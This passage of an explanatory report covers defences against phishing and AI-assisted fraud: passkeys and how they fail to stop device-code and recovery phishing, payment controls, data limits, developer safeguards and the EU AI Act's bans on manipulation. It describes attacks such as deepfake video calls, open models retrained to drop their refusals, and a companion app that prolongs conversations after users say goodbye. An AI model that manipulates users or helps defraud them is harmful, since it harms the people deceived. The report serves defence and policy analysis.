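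NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, part of the US government's guidelines on digital identity, requires sites to let people use password managers. Sites must also reject any new password on a blocklist of common or leaked ones, and disable a password after at most 100 failed attempts in a row. Because of this limit, the blocklist only needs to cover the passwords that an attacker would try before reaching it.

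Limits on guessing do much less against an attacker who has one of the owner's old passwords. Cutting the guess budget from 1,000 to 10 would have lowered the success rate of Li and Wang's model only from 51% to 43%, because its best guess is the unchanged old password. NIST also recommends clearing the count of failures whenever the owner logs in, so total guesses over a year can far exceed 100.

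In *Making the Memorable Unguessable*, Adjei and Vargas Martin tried to make passwords that people can remember without a password manager. Their program joins random four-character fragments of a user's personal facts and adds a digit and a symbol. The 60 people who completed the study remembered these better than fully random passwords, but the personal facts make them easier to guess. For 70 of 200 test accounts, a list of at most 50,000 candidates built from the user's facts contained the right password. A list that short would almost never contain a fully random password. A limit of 100 tries would stop an attacker from working through the list, but the limit wouldn't apply to a thief with a copy of the site's scrambled passwords.

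The design hides each real password among 19 decoys. A thief who cracks all 20 still has to guess which is real, and logging in with a decoy sets off an alarm. In Adjei and Vargas Martin's tests, models were only slightly better than chance at picking out the real password.

These protections do not stop people from giving a password away. A password manager normally fills in a password only on the site it belongs to, but a user who thinks a fake site is real can copy the password and paste it in.

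### Why a passkey does not work on a fake site

A passkey leaves the user with nothing to give away. When someone sets one up, their device creates two linked keys. It sends the public key to the site and keeps the private one, which it labels with the site's domain, such as example.com. (Many people back up their private keys through an encrypted service, so that they work on all their devices.) W3C's *Web Authentication* (2026), the web standard behind passkeys, sets out what happens at each login. In simplified form:

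1. The site sends the browser a random number, called a challenge.
2. The browser passes the challenge on to the device's passkey store, together with the address of the page that sent it. The browser knows this address from its own connection, so the page can't lie about it.
3. The device looks for a passkey with a matching domain. If there is none, the login stops here.
4. The user approves with a fingerprint, a face scan or a PIN, and the device uses the private key to sign the challenge and the address together.
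5. The site uses the public key to check the signature, and confirms that it covers the right challenge and the right address.

Suppose someone follows a link to a perfect copy of their bank's site at a slightly different address and is sure it is real. The fake site can relay a real challenge from the bank, but the browser reports the fake address and the device has no passkey for it, so the login fails at step 3. Even if the device did sign, the signature would cover the wrong address and the bank would reject it at step 5. The victim also has no secret that a convincing message could get them to type in or read out.

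A six-digit code from a text message or an app still depends on the target's judgement. A victim fooled by a fake site types the code into it, and the fake site enters the code on the real one before it expires. NIST defines phishing resistance as protection that works "without relying on the vigilance of the claimant" (the person logging in), and excludes every method in which people type in a code.

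Berladskyy and Aßmuth (2026), in *An Analysis of Attack Vectors Against FIDO2 Authentication*, reviewed known and new attacks on passkeys and concluded that the claim that they resist phishing largely holds. Similarly, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), in a statement included in the FIDO Alliance's *Passkeys are more secure than traditional ways to log in*, considers large-scale attacks on correctly implemented passkeys unlikely because attackers can't easily reuse or relay what the device sends.

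### How many people use passkeys

Most of the adoption figures come from the FIDO Alliance, the industry group that promotes passkeys. It estimates that 5 billion passkeys are in use (FIDO Alliance, 2026). For *The State of Passkeys 2026* (FIDO Alliance, 2026), a polling firm surveyed 11,000 adults in ten countries who regularly log in to online services. Three quarters had enabled a passkey on at least some accounts, and 49% used passkeys most of the time or whenever possible.

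Sign-in records give a lower figure. The FIDO Alliance's *Passkey Index* (2025) combined data from nine large companies, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft. About 93% of their accounts could use a passkey and 36% had one, but only 26% of sign-ins used one. These companies are also among the most eager to adopt passkeys.

Passkey support is much less common on smaller sites. In *State of Passkey Authentication in the Wild*, Bhardwaj and Sastry (2026) scanned the 100,000 most popular websites, as ranked in March 2025, and found passkey support on 9,397. The share was 20% among the top 100 sites and 6.9% among those ranked 50,000 to 100,000. Many of these sites supported passkeys only through a "Sign in with Google" button or a similar option.

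Most of the large services that have adopted passkeys also accept passwords, so an attacker can still talk someone who usually logs in with a passkey into typing a password. Workplaces have the same problem. In the FIDO Alliance's survey of 1,400 decision-makers at larger organisations, 68% said their organisation had deployed passkeys or was piloting or rolling them out, but 57% said employees mostly signed in with a method that can be phished.

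### Ways around a passkey

People lose phones, so every service needs a way to let them back in without their passkey. Okta, which sells login systems, describes attackers who look for organisations where employees can reset their own access with a code that can be phished. They phone an employee while triggering the reset, and the employee reads out the code, so the attackers never need the passkey.

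A stricter recovery process may only lead attackers to deceive someone else. In the FIDO Alliance's survey, 40% of organisations that were confident about restoring lost access cited verification by a manager or colleague as a reason, but that person can be deceived too. Private users may have no one who can vouch for them. NCSC's *Passkeys* points out that a backup helps only if the user has also set up recovery for the account that holds it.

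Consent screens are a harder problem, because the victim logs in to the real site. Televisions and printers lack convenient keyboards, so some services let people connect them by entering a short code on a phone or computer. In device code phishing, the attacker starts this process on their own machine and persuades the victim to enter the code. Microsoft's *Storm-2372 conducts device code phishing campaign* (2025) describes a group that had used the technique against governments, charities and companies since August 2024. Because the site's address is genuine, a passkey may work as designed without stopping the victim from giving the attacker access.

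The technique has spread quickly. Okta's *Device code phishing* (2026) cites the security company Push Security, which counted 15 times as many of these attacks on Microsoft 365 users within the first months of 2026. The codes normally expire after 15 minutes, which used to limit mass emailing. Help Net Security's *AI-enabled device code phishing campaign exploits OAuth flow for account takeover* reports that attackers got around this limit by automatically generating codes as needed.

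According to *Revisiting sound guidance* (Walton, 2026), the most effective defence is to switch this kind of login off wherever it isn't needed. The system then no longer accepts the request, so an employee can't approve it. Changing the victim's password after an attack is not enough, because the attacker stays logged in until someone ends the session.

A passkey can verify which site is making a request, but not whether the user understands it. W3C's definition of user consent includes "reading and understanding prompts", which no device can check.

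### Payments

When an employee pays a fraudulent invoice, the bank's site and the login are real and the employee intends to pay; only the reason for the payment is false. Microsoft's *Email threat landscape* (2026) describes an automated campaign of business email compromise, in which fraudsters typically pose as a manager or supplier to get money. The campaign reached more than 67,000 people in 42,000 organisations in under three hours. That is fewer than two people per organisation on average, so a report from one employee would rarely have protected a colleague.

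For bank transfers, the closest equivalent to a passkey's address check is a check on the payee's name. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to compare the name the customer enters with the name on the receiving account before a transfer. But a mismatch only produces a warning, and the customer can pay anyway. A fraudster who has persuaded the victim to pay may also have prepared them for the warning.

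A second approval requires the attacker to fool two people. The chance that the fraud succeeds is the chance of fooling the first person multiplied by the chance of fooling the second once the first has agreed. Suppose the chance of fooling the first is 10%. If the second person checks the request independently and is equally easy to fool, the fraud's chance of success falls to 1%. If the second person approves 80% of the fraudulent requests that the first approves, it falls only to 8%. The second approver therefore needs information that did not come from the first, such as the original contract.

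A call-back lets an employee check a request through a channel the attacker does not control, as long as the employee uses a phone number already on file. In 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong was suspicious of an email about a secret transaction, but then joined a video call with AI-generated fakes of the finance chief and other colleagues, and sent about $25 million. The employee did seek reassurance, but on a call that the fraudsters had set up.

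Delays give people time to reconsider or to talk to someone else. Since October 2024, UK banks have been able to hold a payment for up to four business days if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. How much a hold helps depends on how quickly the victim would realise the truth. If they have a chance h of doing so each day, a four-day hold stops a share 1 − (1 − h)⁴ of payments. Someone who thinks their manager sent an urgent request may well see the manager the next day. If h is 30%, the hold stops 76% of these payments. A victim of a romance scam may have trusted the scammer for months. If h is 1%, the hold stops 4%. These values of h are invented, but delays probably work better against scams that rely on urgency than against scams that rely on a long relationship.

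There is little direct evidence of how many payments such controls prevent, because the large phishing trials stopped at a click or a typed password. But Heiding and colleagues' profit formula can be used to calculate how effective a control would have to be to make an attack unprofitable. With a 10% click rate, 2.35% of clicks bringing in money and $136 per success, a message earns about 32 cents on average and costs 9 cents. A control would have to stop 72% of the successful frauds to remove the profit. At 3 cents a message, the cost in Braunschweig, it would have to stop 91%, so controls need to be more effective as AI makes attacks cheaper.

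### Disclosures and beliefs

A secret can't be recovered once someone has read it, unlike a payment, which a bank can sometimes recover. The main protection is to limit what one person can disclose. For example, an employee who can't open the customer database can't be tricked into sending it. Czybik and colleagues recommend giving each account only the access it needs and dividing networks into separate parts, so that an intruder who gets into one can't easily reach the rest. They consider such technical controls more reliable than awareness training or removing public data.

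No comparable protection exists for opinions. A passkey works because a device can check whether a site's domain matches and block the login if it doesn't. No similar check can distinguish a belief that someone reached through good reasons from one that a chatbot manipulated them into. Nobody can delay a change of mind the way a bank can hold a transfer for four days, and few people would want an institution to have the power to approve their opinions.

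Some rules let people undo what they were persuaded to do. For example, EU consumers have 14 days to cancel most online purchases, though voters can't cancel a vote. Even when people can cancel, they have to change their minds in time, and a persuasive conversation can have lasting effects. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, more than a third of the change in people's views remained a month later.

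### Giving attackers less data

Another approach is to reduce what an attacker can learn about people. The program in the Braunschweig experiment ran a search on each person's email address and read only the first five results. Czybik and colleagues therefore suggest limiting the personal details that can be linked to an address. They accept that universities and public bodies can't remove names, roles and contact details altogether, because the public needs them.

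Their results make it hard to predict how much this would achieve. The people with the longest profiles clicked least, perhaps for reasons unrelated to profile length, but a few public facts were enough to make personal messages work better than generic ones. Shortening a long profile might therefore achieve nothing. Removing every link between an address and a person could help more, but an attacker can also start from a name and an employer, as Chen and colleagues' agent did.

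An organisation might gain more by not publishing who works with whom than by deleting biographies, because Francia and colleagues' emails improved when they mentioned a coworker and a shared project.

Partly deleting records of conversations with chatbots has the same problem. Park and colleagues' digital twins stayed nearly as accurate with only a fifth of each interview, so keeping less of each record is a weak protection unless very little remains.

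A chatbot could instead save a fact only when the user asks it to. That would have prevented nearly all of the ChatGPT notes that Dash and colleagues examined. But it would also make the chatbot less helpful, and it would not remove any conversations the company keeps. For now, a passkey on the account may protect a user's saved memories better than editing them. It keeps strangers out but does not limit how the company uses the data.

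### What AI developers can prevent

Developers train their models to refuse to help with fraud. This works when the request reveals its purpose, but many parts of a scam look harmless on their own. A conference invitation is a phishing email only if the conference is fake or the link is malicious, and the model usually can't check either. The scam-centre workers whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed mostly used ChatGPT to translate and polish messages, as millions of honest people do.

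Account bans rely on more information, because a company can look for patterns across many conversations and accounts. OpenAI and Anthropic have both found scam operations this way. But a company can ban an account only after noticing the abuse, and the dating-app personas had sent more than two million messages in two weeks.

Neither measure works on an open model that runs on the attacker's own computer. The company that released it can't see the conversations or close an account, and the attacker can retrain the model to remove its refusals. Czybik and colleagues assumed that an attacker would choose open models for secrecy. They used models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, small by current standards, and produced material for 4,010 people in about 50 hours on one graphics processor.

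Safeguards on commercial models can still lower the quality of attacks by pushing attackers towards open models. In a small trial with volunteers, ChatGPT wrote better profiles than the open models had. But open models keep improving, and the weak ones used in Braunschweig were already good enough to beat the generic emails.

Some developers' safety frameworks also set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and commit the developer to stronger safeguards once a model crosses one. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation, which covers models that could systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm on a large scale. OpenAI had removed persuasion from the risks tracked in its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, leaving the problem to its usage policies and other rules. A threshold for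 severe, large-scale harm is unlikely to prevent ordinary fraud, because a model can help defraud thousands of people without being unusually persuasive.

### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned two kinds of manipulation since 2 February 2025. The first ban covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if the techniques appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken. The second covers systems that distort people's behaviour by exploiting a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, a list that does not include loneliness or gullibility. Both bans apply only if the system also causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

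The European Commission published non-binding guidelines on the bans in February 2025. The Commission interprets harm broadly, including financial and psychological harm as well as physical injury, and recognises that small harms can add up. Lawful persuasion remains allowed.

Some of the effects studied in this field meet the harm threshold much more easily than others. An AI that talks someone out of their savings clearly causes significant harm, but that is already fraud. A companion app that keeps a user talking for another 82 seconds after one goodbye probably doesn't meet the threshold, though it might if it did so every night to someone already dependent on it. The threshold is even harder to apply to a political chatbot that moves opinions by nine points, because someone would have to establish that the new opinion is a significant harm.

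It is also hard to prove that a particular person would have decided differently without the system's influence. An authority would probably need the company's cooperation or data to run a randomised experiment, and the result would still not show which users the system had swayed.

The bans have applied since February 2025, and national authorities enforce them. Since 2 August 2025, these authorities have been able to fine companies up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Fines can deter a company that sells a chatbot in Europe but are unlikely to deter a scam centre in Myanmar.

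The Commission itself oversees the developers of general-purpose models, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine those who break the Act's rules on these models. Its voluntary 2025 code of practice lists harmful manipulation among four risks that developers of the most capable models should assess. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The small open models in the Braunschweig experiment were trained with far fewer.
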